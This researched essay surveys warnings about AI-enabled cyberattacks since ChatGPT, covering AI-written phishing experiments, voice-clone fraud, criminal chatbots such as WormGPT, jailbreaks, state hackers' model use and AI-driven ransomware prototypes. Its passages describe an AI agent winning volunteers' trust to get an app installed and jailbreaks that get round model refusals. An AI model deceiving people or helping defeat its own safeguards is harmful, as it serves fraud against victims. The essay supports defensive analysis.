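# Expert warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks since ChatGPT, and what followed

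## What a cyberattack involves, and what experts expected when ChatGPT appeared

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into computer systems without permission, or to stop them from working, usually for money, espionage or sabotage. Criminals and states had been doing this for decades before November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write fluent prose and usable computer code. Since then, security agencies, artificial intelligence (AI) developers, academics and security firms have warned that AI would cause serious damage through cyberattacks. Some meant better-written scam emails, while others meant software that breaks into a company's systems without human direction. These two threats appeared years apart.

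### An ordinary ransomware attack

In May 2021 criminals brought down the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. They used ransomware, a kind of malware (software written to do harm) that locks data until the victim pays a ransom. The case is unusually well documented because the HSE's board commissioned and published an outside review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

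The attack began with phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into opening harmful files. On 16 March the attackers sent an email with an Excel spreadsheet attached. An employee opened the spreadsheet two days later, which installed malware on that one workstation. By 23 March the attackers had made sure their access would survive a restart. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use. The software was set to monitor, not block, and little else happened for the next five weeks.

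The attackers came back on 7 May. They started using accounts with administrator powers, explored the network and got into the HSE's servers. By 12 May they were also inside the systems of seven hospitals. At one hospital they repeatedly failed to log in, then probably used a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The code or method for using a vulnerability is called an exploit. The hospital had not patched this known vulnerability, meaning it had not installed a software update to fix it. Attackers value zero-days more highly. These are vulnerabilities that have no fix yet, usually because the software's makers don't know about them. On 12 and 13 May the attackers opened folders, bundled files into archives and visited a file-sharing site. They set off the ransomware at about one in the morning on 14 May.

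Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain: research on the target, entry, spread through the network, then theft or disruption. The attackers in this case seem to have done little research. PwC noted that a more sophisticated attacker might have gathered intelligence in advance, and judged that these attackers got by with relatively well-known techniques and software. The chain is also useful for asking where AI might help. Google DeepMind (2025) built a framework for testing AI's offensive abilities that covers every phase.

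To contain the attack, the HSE switched off its whole network, which served more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. Staff went back to pen and paper, and radiotherapy stopped for days at five centres. The attackers demanded almost $20 million. The HSE says it did not pay, but the attackers posted the decryption key anyway, six days after the attack. Even with the key, recovery took until late September. In *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, counted €51 million of HSE spending in 2021 alone and noted that nobody had worked out the full cost. The damage could have been much worse if the ransomware had spread by itself, as it did in the 2017 NotPetya attack, which is still a yardstick for damage.

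### Language models and agents

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to what a user types, using patterns it learned from a huge amount of other text rather than rules that people wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the model as a network of simple processing nodes, where the strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

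In a second stage, developers refine the result by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't. For mathematics or computer code, the reward can depend on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Such checks suit hacking rather well, since an exploit either works or fails.

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to software tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes and the controls of a computer, so that it can carry out a task in many steps without instructions for each one. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model writes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next action. In the Irish attack, somebody had to look round each server and decide where to go next, and an agent could in principle do both.

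A developer's ability to stop misuse also depends on who holds the model's weights. Companies keep the weights of many frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) on their own servers, where they can block requests and close accounts. Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model, and the developer can't block requests to those copies or cut off access to them.

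### Ability, use and damage

A warning about AI and cyberattacks can concern ability (what AI can do), use (what attackers do with it) or damage (what harm results). People often confuse these, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Most tests of AI models measure what the models can do, not how attackers would use them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues for adding realistic models of attackers' behavior and economic measures. It rates one of the uses of AI it examines as only a moderate risk, because the operational advantage to an attacker is limited. The useful concept here is uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the other tools available. The people who attacked the HSE succeeded with a spreadsheet. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, told Wilson (2026) in *The AI cyber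 threat is already here*, "Most attackers don't get points for style." Few of them will spend time and money on zero-days if they can get in for free by phishing.

The damage from an attack also depends on more than the tools attackers use, as a rough comparison from the Irish case suggests. The attackers who hit the HSE tried to run the same ransomware at Ireland's Department of Health on the same day. A monitoring firm had raised the alarm at the department on 13 May, and a security tool installed that day blocked nearly all of the ransomware. The Comptroller and Auditor General put the department's direct costs at almost €650,000, compared with €51 million for the HSE. Better defence explains only part of that gap, because the department is far smaller, but most of the department's systems did escape encryption.

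*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best example of a warning that was right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about the damage. It describes a hypothetical future in which AI techniques speed up the search for software flaws. At first these techniques make well-defended systems safer. After a year or two, crime groups in eastern Europe also adopt them and release "WannaLaugh", ransomware that they keep updating with dozens of new exploits. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to get their data back, for a total of at least €3 billion.

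The paper offered this as an illustration and said that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction. The ability did arrive, though later than the paper's five-year horizon. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026). The epidemic has not followed, and Wilson, writing in November 2026, found little evidence that the average hacker was using AI to exploit zero-days on a large scale. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense had counted 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of that year. AI may have helped with some of them, but the firm found none that AI had run.

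### The state of opinion in late 2022

The worries predated ChatGPT. Brundage and colleagues had described most of them in February 2018, after a workshop in Oxford in 2017. The 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later the chief executive of Anthropic. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, meaning by early 2023.

Their central argument was economic. An attacker normally has to choose between reach and quality. Mass phishing costs little but rarely works, while spear phishing, which tailors the message to one person, works better but takes skilled labour. If a machine can do the tailoring, attackers largely no longer have to choose. More people can then mount such attacks, more often, and against victims who were not worth the effort before. The attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. Their argument extended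 to the search for software flaws, which is also limited by labour.

They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although they cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within twelve months. Even the system that won a 2016 American contest in automated hacking had done poorly against human experts.

Almost five years later, the evidence was only a little better. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, had commissioned a study from the security firm WithSecure. The study, *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (Aksela, Marchal and colleagues, 2022), came out on 13 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT. It used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as its example of a capable text generator, and reported "little evidence of AI-enabled attacks in the wild". The exceptions were frauds that used cloned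 voices. One cost a British energy company $243,000 in 2019, and another sought $35 million from a bank in 2020.

They also cautioned against taking much comfort from this, because attackers run their AI on their own machines, which investigators seldom see, and an email written by a model looks like any other email. That is a fair point, and the 2018 paper had made much the same one. It also means that nobody could easily check their belief that states were "very likely" using AI already.

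Aksela and colleagues went on to date their expectations, as British government assessments would in 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Attacks expected |
|---|---|
| Already possible, or within two years (to the end of 2024) | Tailored phishing and choice of victims; impersonation by cloned voice or face; fake online personas; password guessing; fooling voice and face recognition |
| Two to five years (to the end of 2027) | Gathering information on targets from public sources; hiding from detection; finding vulnerabilities; automated attack campaigns |
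| More than five years | Malware that plans its own campaign, adapts to what it meets and spreads without human direction |

The order follows from what machine learning was good at in 2022. Companies had already built systems that profile people and imitate their speech and writing, and social media supplied the data, so criminals only had to repurpose them. There was far less good data on how networks behave, and there were hardly any public models for evading detection. Autonomous malware looked harder still, because it would have to learn by trial and error inside the victim's network, where errors set off alarms. The models were also too large to pack into malware. And according to the paper, text and image generators struggled with anything that has strict formatting rules, such as computer code. This last objection was already outdated when the paper was published, since people were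 getting working code from ChatGPT.

They expected states to go first and less skilled attackers to follow within five years. The obstacles were immature technology, a shortage of data, a shortage of AI skills among criminals, and a lack of motive while the old methods still worked. By skills they meant the expertise to build and tune models, which a criminal group might have to buy on the dark web. A chatbot that takes instructions in plain English removed much of that obstacle, and their analysis did not really account for this. Their point about motive has held up much better, and Hutchins was still saying more or less the same thing four years later.

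The study's summary overstates one point. It says that "conventional cyberattacks will become obsolete", pushing criminals towards AI. The body of the study says only that criminals would adopt AI faster if defenders became good enough to make conventional attacks obsolete. That has not happened, and the number of extortion attacks that Orange Cyberdefense tracks rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025. The firm's head of security research told Wilson that AI was not driving the problem.

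Phishing was the main concern in 2022 because the AI tools of the time were best at imitating people. Once users saw ChatGPT write code, attention moved to malware and whether people with no skill could now make their own. Concern then turned, at nearly the same time, to software flaws and whole intrusions. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reported that by December 2025 fully autonomous AI attacks looked unavoidable. Mythos Preview turned attention to software flaws the following April. Early users of it and of a rival OpenAI model told Axios, for *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026), that the models improved speed, scale and the ability to turn flaws into working exploits, but did not introduce new kinds of hacking. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) describes how one hacker's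 agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from 25 September 2026. They got into about 100 companies, and the model fees came to about $5,000. Aksela and colleagues had expected AI to plan its own campaigns only after the end of 2027, partly because the models would not fit inside malware. The hacker avoided that limit by paying for the models by use and running the attack from outside.

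## Phishing, impersonation and fraud

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 27 March, four months after the chatbot's release, was one of the first official warnings about it. Specialists from across Europol, the European Union's police agency, had held workshops to look for criminal uses. They argued that people could often recognise a basic scam by its bad spelling and grammar, but that a criminal with only a little English could now write like a bank or a chief executive, and produce such messages "faster, much more authentically, and at significantly increased scale".

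The specialists had worked with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When they repeated their examples with GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, all of them still worked and some of the answers were better. They also expected criminals to combine chatbots with tools for faking voices and video. The tests were decent evidence of what the models could do, but the report describes no actual fraud.

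Other agencies gave similar warnings that month. The US Federal Trade Commission warned about calls that used cloned voices to impersonate relatives in trouble, and told people to call the relative back on a number they knew. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said chatbots would help attackers who had technical skill but wrote badly in their victims' language. In January 2024 it judged that AI would help attackers most with social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines).

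In SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity in the AI age* (2023), Ev Kontsevoy of the security firm Teleport expected large numbers of bots that would know what was going on at people's companies and phone them pretending to be their boss.

### What AI changes in a scam

A targeted scam starts with research on the victim. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated this research for about half of the 101 volunteers in their experiment, who were mostly students and others around universities. Their tool searched the web using the affiliation and field each volunteer had given, usually stopped after two to five sources, and wrote a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The same work took the researchers about 23 minutes per person by hand,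 plus ten minutes to write the email.

Europol described the use of AI to write phishing messages. Developers can't easily block this because a phishing email and an honest invitation may contain the same words and differ only in the sender's intention. A model that refused to write either would be useless for ordinary correspondence.

Many frauds also need a conversation, sometimes lasting months. In romance-baiting, workers befriend strangers online and then pass them to a senior colleague, who talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside these operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat so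 far. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

That had apparently not changed much by August 2026, when Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, showed some of the criminals' software at the Black Hat security conference. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), one program drafts replies to suit a particular victim and includes voice cloning. Huber stressed that such tools don't automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming", whereas Kontsevoy's armies of bots would not need a person.

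Voice-cloning programs use a recording of someone to generate new speech that sounds like them. By 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E system needed only a few seconds of audio. SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) describes how Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Florida, heard what sounded like her daughter crying on the phone in 2025. The voice said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer then asked for bail, and within the hour Brightwell had handed $15,000 in cash to a courier. Scammers can also clone an official's voice, as in the case described in Cole's *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (2026).

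Fraudsters can also use face-swapping programs to replace their own faces during video calls. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders described the use of such synthetic media, including in short calls to "prove" that the person in the photographs was real.

Finally, a machine can repeat most of this for thousands of people. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) produced 4,010 personalised emails in about 50 hours on one graphics chip, for about $120. One of the researchers also wrote 100 by hand, taking seven minutes each. At that pace, all 4,010 would have taken one person nearly twelve working weeks.

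### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers usually test phishing by sending harmless imitations and counting how many people click the link. Hoxhunt, a security training company, ran the earliest large comparison of AI-written and human-written phishing emails, which SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in March. In August, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's emails with ones that people wrote using a manual of persuasion techniques. In October, IBM published a test on a healthcare company's staff, which Axios covered in *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* (2023).

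| Test | People | Clicked on AI-written email | Clicked on human-written email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt, March 2023 | over 53,000 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, August 2023 | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| IBM, October 2023 | about 1,600 | 11% | 14% |
| Heiding and colleagues, December 2024 | 101 | 54% (personalised) | 54% (one email for the whole group) |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 7,700 | 10.0% (personalised), 3.7% (generic) | 24.2% (personalised), 4.1% (generic) |

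The rates are only comparable within a row, because the audiences differed too much between rows. Human-written emails did better in all three 2023 tests, but only slightly in the two large ones. IBM's team spent about 16 hours on its emails, compared with five minutes using ChatGPT, according to the ABA Banking Journal. An attacker who can save that much work might well accept a click rate three percentage points lower.

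The 2024 result is weaker evidence than it looks that AI had caught up with human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so one click moved the rate by four percentage points. The volunteers had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click. The human experts had written a single message about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. The experiment still shows that AI could do the whole job unaided, and letting a human correct its work raised the click rate only to 56%.

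Czybik and colleagues ran a much more realistic test on the staff of a German university, who knew that a phishing exercise was coming but not exactly when. The human again did far better than the AI. However, the researchers used only small open-weight models on their own hardware, partly to protect people's privacy, and they regard 10% as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. That seems right, as the best models of 2026 are far more capable.

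Their headline finding, that personalisation by AI "almost triples" the click rate, overstates the effect. Most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the researchers could find nothing online, while the personalised ones could only go to staff with some public information. In the small control groups of staff who did have public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%. Compared with those groups, personalisation comes closer to doubling the rate than tripling it. The people with the most information online were also the least likely to fall for a personalised email. The models tended to paraphrase a long profile into something vague, but stuck to the details when given only two or three.

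Click rates measure only the first step of a fraud. Gressel and colleagues tested slower scams, in which the scammer has to earn trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and one called its company "almost addictive". The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the results don't show much about how AI compares with experienced scammers. The staff were perhaps more comparable to newly trafficked workers with a script.

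### What one victim costs

Heiding and colleagues published enough figures to calculate what an attacker spends per person who loses money. This is the cost of one email divided by the chance that the recipient clicks, then by the chance that a click leads to a payment. The figures below use their assumption of a low-wage attacker, who could otherwise earn $5.47 an hour.

| | Human expert | AI tool |
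|---|---|---|
| Labour per email | 30 minutes, $2.74 | 1 minute, $0.09 |
| Other costs per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Cost per click | $5.07 | $0.26 |
| Chance that a click pays | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| **Cost per paying victim** | **about $216** | **about $11** |

They estimate that an attacker takes an average of $136 from each victim. A human expert therefore loses about $80 per victim and would earn more in an ordinary job, while an attacker using the AI tool makes about $125. Building the tool would cost an estimated $16,120, which the attacker recovers after roughly 10,000 emails. These figures quantify the economic argument that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018.

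Some of these figures are uncertain. The researchers had no credible figure for how often a click leads to a successful fraud, so they used 2.35%, the median rate at which clicks on legitimate marketing lead to sales. They also left out the work that follows a click. The human column is based on half an hour of new work for every target, but the experts in the experiment wrote one email for about 25 people. If the half hour were spread over all of them, a paying victim would have cost about $9, slightly less than with AI. So AI saves money only when the targets have too little in common for one good email to fit them all, as is the case for most criminals who want to reach thousands of people.

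### Recorded harm

The best-known case occurred in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. The employee suspected phishing, but made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call on which everyone else, including the apparent chief financial officer and several colleagues, was fake. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage, so the fraud may not have required much live conversation.

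Later that year Hong Kong police broke up a romance ring that had used AI-made faces on video calls. It had taken more than $46 million, according to Stone (2026), in *Deepfake Crypto Scams*. (A deepfake is a video, recording or image that AI has made or altered to show a person doing or saying something they didn't.)

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which collects complaints from the public about online crime, is the first in its series to have a section on AI. In 2025 the bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI total, but these complaints accounted for only 7% of all investment fraud losses.

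The FBI says its AI count may be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* noted. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and they are unlikely to notice that a chatbot translated a message. Many don't report scams at all. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimated from a survey that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times what victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission. Victims may also inflate the FBI's count by blaming AI for a voice that a human faked. The count doesn't measure how much AI added to losses, because some people who lost money to an AI-generated celebrity endorsement would have lost it to a well-written fake made without AI.

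Europol's warning came true in stages. AI could already write fluent scam messages when Europol issued the warning, and by the end of 2024 it could also do the research and tailor each email. By then, less than two years after the warning, scam compounds were using AI routinely. The damage is harder to date because the FBI had no separate figure for AI-related losses before 2025. It is certainly large, but so far AI has mostly made existing frauds more productive, and most reported losses still have no known link to AI.

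### Defences that don't depend on spotting a fake

Filters and vigilance both depend on recognising fakes. When Czybik and colleagues put 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial spam filter, it flagged one. AI may do better. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the tests included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how much genuine email it would block. Studies of whether staff training helps have had conflicting results.

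CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026) reported an Interpol warning that a familiar voice on a call is no longer proof of who is speaking. The usual advice is to hang up and contact the person through a number or channel already known to be theirs, a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. Businesses can similarly confirm each unusual payment request through a second channel and require a second person to approve it.

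The check does expose the fraud when people make it. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, and Brightwell by reaching her daughter, who had been at work all morning. In both cases the money had already gone, because the scammers had given their victims reasons not to check sooner: the transaction was secret, the police had taken the daughter's phone, and the bank mustn't know what the cash was for. A company can make the check compulsory, so that the decision doesn't rest with the person under pressure, but families have to rely on someone remembering the advice while distressed.

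Czybik and colleagues recommend technical measures to limit the damage from phishing for passwords, though these don't help when victims send the money themselves. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing the network into separate parts, makes it harder for an intruder to spread as the attackers did at the HSE.

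Checking someone's identity through a second channel is also least useful against investment fraud, which costs the most. Someone who has spent two months talking to an invented investor has no other number to call, because the investor doesn't exist outside the chat. The victim can still check the investment by asking a financial regulator whether it has authorised the platform.

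## Malware written by or for unskilled attackers

Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, the security firm Check Point was also warning about its ability to write code. Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) wrote in *OpwnAI* that it could help less-skilled attackers "effortlessly launch cyber-attacks". Hackers have long derided people who attack with tools they could not have written themselves as "script kiddies". The worry was that a chatbot would now write those tools on request.

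In January 2023, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* described three cases from criminal forums. One person had used ChatGPT to write a program that finds files of 12 common types and sends copies to a server. Someone calling himself USDoD posted an encryption script, said it was the first he had ever written, and admitted that OpenAI's software had helped him finish it. Another person shared code for showing cryptocurrency prices on an illegal marketplace.

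Check Point concluded that many of the criminals using OpenAI's tools had "no development skills at all", but its own cases only weakly support this. The person who wrote the file-stealing program had already shared several other attack scripts, and Check Point thought he was showing less technical criminals what to do. USDoD did seem unable to program, but he was not new to crime, since he sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies. His script also had errors that someone would have had to fix before it could work as ransomware. Check Point called the tools "pretty basic". In *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that the code wasn't that good, but he expected it to improve and thought it already gave unskilled attackers something new.

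Mikko Hyppönen, head of research at WithSecure, went further at the RSA security conference that spring, saying, "We are now actually starting to see attacks using large language models," according to Treasury & Risk (2023). He told an interviewer about an email from a malware writer who boasted of making a "completely new virus" with ChatGPT. The email is weak evidence about beginners, because its sender already wrote malware.

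### What a beginner still lacked

OpenAI had published its own assessment in March 2023 in the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them. The card reported that outside security experts had tried the model on hacking tasks. GPT-4 could draft phishing emails, summarise stolen data and explain some vulnerabilities in programs short enough for it to take in at once. It was poor at building exploits for the flaws it found, and it made things up. OpenAI judged that it was no better than existing tools for researching a target, exploiting vulnerabilities or navigating a network.

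That was probably right, but it didn't quite answer Check Point. A beginner can't use most existing tools, so a model no better than those tools could still help, a possibility the experts hadn't tested.

Marcus Hutchins, who has a lot of experience with malware, explained in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023) why the chatbot might not help unskilled attackers much. The code it gave him contained errors, which he noticed because he could read code and knew how malware works. Someone who couldn't program would have no idea why their code had failed. Asking again wasn't a reliable fix, because the chatbot gave different answers to the same request.

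Even working code is only one part of an attack. Ransomware uses ordinary encryption, as many legitimate programs do. Attackers also have to get into a network and spread through it before anyone stops them, as they did at the HSE. They then have to negotiate with the victim and launder the money without getting caught. A beginner in 2023 could ask a chatbot about any of this, but had no practice at it and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

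Beginners could also get most of what they needed without AI. Criminals have sold each other ready-made malware for decades, and since the 2000s many have rented it out as a service, with customer support. A chatbot therefore helps beginners less than it appears to.

### Chatbots for criminals

ChatGPT refuses many requests for malware, and in the summer of 2023 people began selling chatbots that supposedly didn't. WormGPT appeared on a hacking forum in June, with licences priced from €500 to €5,000. The journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023) traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had previously sold data-stealing malware. The programmer said about 200 customers had paid. WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model. Its maker conceded that, apart from its large dataset, it was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a prompt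 that gets round a model's restrictions).

By August he was blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime, and wanted people to see the product as "uncensored" rather than criminal. Information Security Buzz reported that the product disappeared that month, after Krebs's article.

The Hacker News (2023) reported that FraudGPT went on sale in July for $200 a month or $1,700 a year. The security firm Netenrich, which found it, assumed that the seller had moved to the messaging service Telegram because dark web marketplaces often vanish with their users' money. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2023) noted that some researchers suspected both chatbots were scams aimed at the criminals who bought them.

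Successors kept appearing, and in late 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, examined two of them, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. Techzine's *Malicious LLMs lower the threshold for cybercrime* put the price of such tools at as little as $50 a month, and KawaiiGPT was free. Unit 42 got KawaiiGPT to write a ransom note and scripts for moving through a network and copying data out. According to SecurityWeek, KawaiiGPT's makers claimed just over 500 registered users, a small number for a free product.

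Few buyers seem to have got much out of these products. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge University archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads between ChatGPT's release and December 2025, sorted them by computer and read about 3,200. Many users wanted free access to criminal chatbots, but hardly anyone described a success with one. Beginners were better off with ready-made scripts. Experienced programmers saved time, but mostly on ordinary code and often in their day jobs. When one user posted a guide to disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, another replied that malware like this would make a security analyst's job easy.

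Jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots became scarce after late 2024 and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and his co-authors were critical of the AI industry and hadn't expected its safeguards to work, but concluded that the safeguards did slow beginners down.

The forums in the archive are open to anyone, so the study can't show what professional gangs do in private. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would have produced sellers and tutorials on the forums, as earlier ones did, so the lack of them is evidence that no such method had been found. That argument is persuasive for beginners, who are most likely to ask for help in public, but less so for gangs that have no reason to share.

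### What AI companies saw their users do

AI companies have different evidence, because they can read what people type into their models. Microsoft and OpenAI published the first substantial report of this kind in February 2024. They had closed accounts used by five state-backed hacking groups, two working for China and one each for Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models to look up public information, translate technical papers, correct code and draft text that was probably for phishing. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, had read up on satellite communications and radar. OpenAI thought GPT-4 gave the five groups little they couldn't get from tools without AI, and Microsoft had seen no particularly new techniques.

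*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites Forest Blizzard as proof that AI's part in the cyber side of the war in Ukraine is "operational rather than speculative". The case does prove that a military intelligence unit used a chatbot to read about radar, but the unit could have done that reading without one, and none of these groups were beginners.

OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year, a count that included propaganda campaigns as well as hacking. One hacking group in China had sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, and another in Iran had used ChatGPT to debug malware for Android phones. OpenAI had seen no sign that its models had led to a breakthrough in creating new malware. Google reached much the same view of its Gemini models in January 2025, finding that attackers were getting more done but weren't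 doing anything new.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used its Claude model to develop ransomware and had sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged from the seller's requests that this person could not have written or repaired the core of the program, such as the encryption and the parts that hide it from security software, without Claude. Of all the cases the companies had published by then, this is the closest to what Check Point had warned about, because neither the seller nor the buyers needed to know how to write malware. Anthropic did not say whether any buyer had used the ransomware on a victim.

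In October 2025 OpenAI still described attackers as adding AI to old methods to work faster. But the following month Google reported that APT28, another name for Forest Blizzard, had used malware against Ukraine that got its commands from an open-weight model while it was running. Google had not seen this technique in a live operation before. The commands were routine, collecting documents and details of the computer, and any competent hacker could have written them into the program beforehand.

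Each of these companies sees only the misuse it catches on its own models. They also have reasons to look vigilant and to play down how much their products help attackers. But their reports agree fairly well with the forum evidence, which comes from academics with no product to defend.

### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. It contained written instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, in place of the damaging code that ordinary ransomware contains. The model wrote short scripts to search the victim's files, pick out valuable ones, copy them and encrypt them. The scripts could differ each time, which makes them harder for antivirus software to recognise.

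Hyppönen had earlier described three worms (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that his team had found using OpenAI's models to rewrite their own code with each copy. The Next Web (2024) reported that the worms worked and were publicly available, but that nobody had found them in a real network. He said OpenAI could block them, but not malware that used an open-weight model, as PromptLock did.

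ESET had not seen PromptLock attack anyone. It had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and said the program looked unfinished and was probably a proof of concept. Within about ten days, researchers at New York University's engineering school identified it as their own proof of concept, built for an academic paper, *Ransomware 3.0*. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without marking it as research. The program would not have worked outside their laboratory. ESET corrected its account.

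A team of security academics made the first AI-powered ransomware, and it had no victims. It showed that the design works, and a complete run would have cost about 70 cents at commercial prices. It is not evidence of how many criminals use AI. A widely repeated claim that 80% of ransomware attacks involve AI came from a paper that its publisher later withdrew.

### Trials with beginners

Meta tested the warning directly in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) by giving hacking tasks to 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking systems, and the others had technical jobs but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour trying to break into a practice system without AI, then another hour on a different system of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The study found no significant benefit from using the model, either in how many stages of the attack people completed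 or in how quickly they completed them. Beginners may have got through some stages faster, but those stages wouldn't have taken them long anyway. Everyone had an hour's practice before using the model, so the design, if anything, favoured the AI.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better trial at the research organisation RAND for the British government's AI Security Institute, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they gave 157 people three attack chains to complete. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

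| Result of having AI | Beginners | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Beginners gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the AI mainly helped them get started and kept them from giving up. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, which slowed them down, and two in five of those had to ask again at least three times.

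Skill with AI may matter about as much as skill at hacking. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), contestants with little hacking skill but a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking skill who were new to AI solved few challenges. However, Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported that in a much larger contest, experienced teams did better with AI agents and less-skilled teams did worse. Only 120 of that contest's 1,078 teams used agents, and the organisers did not assign the agents at random, so weaker teams may simply have been more eager to try them.

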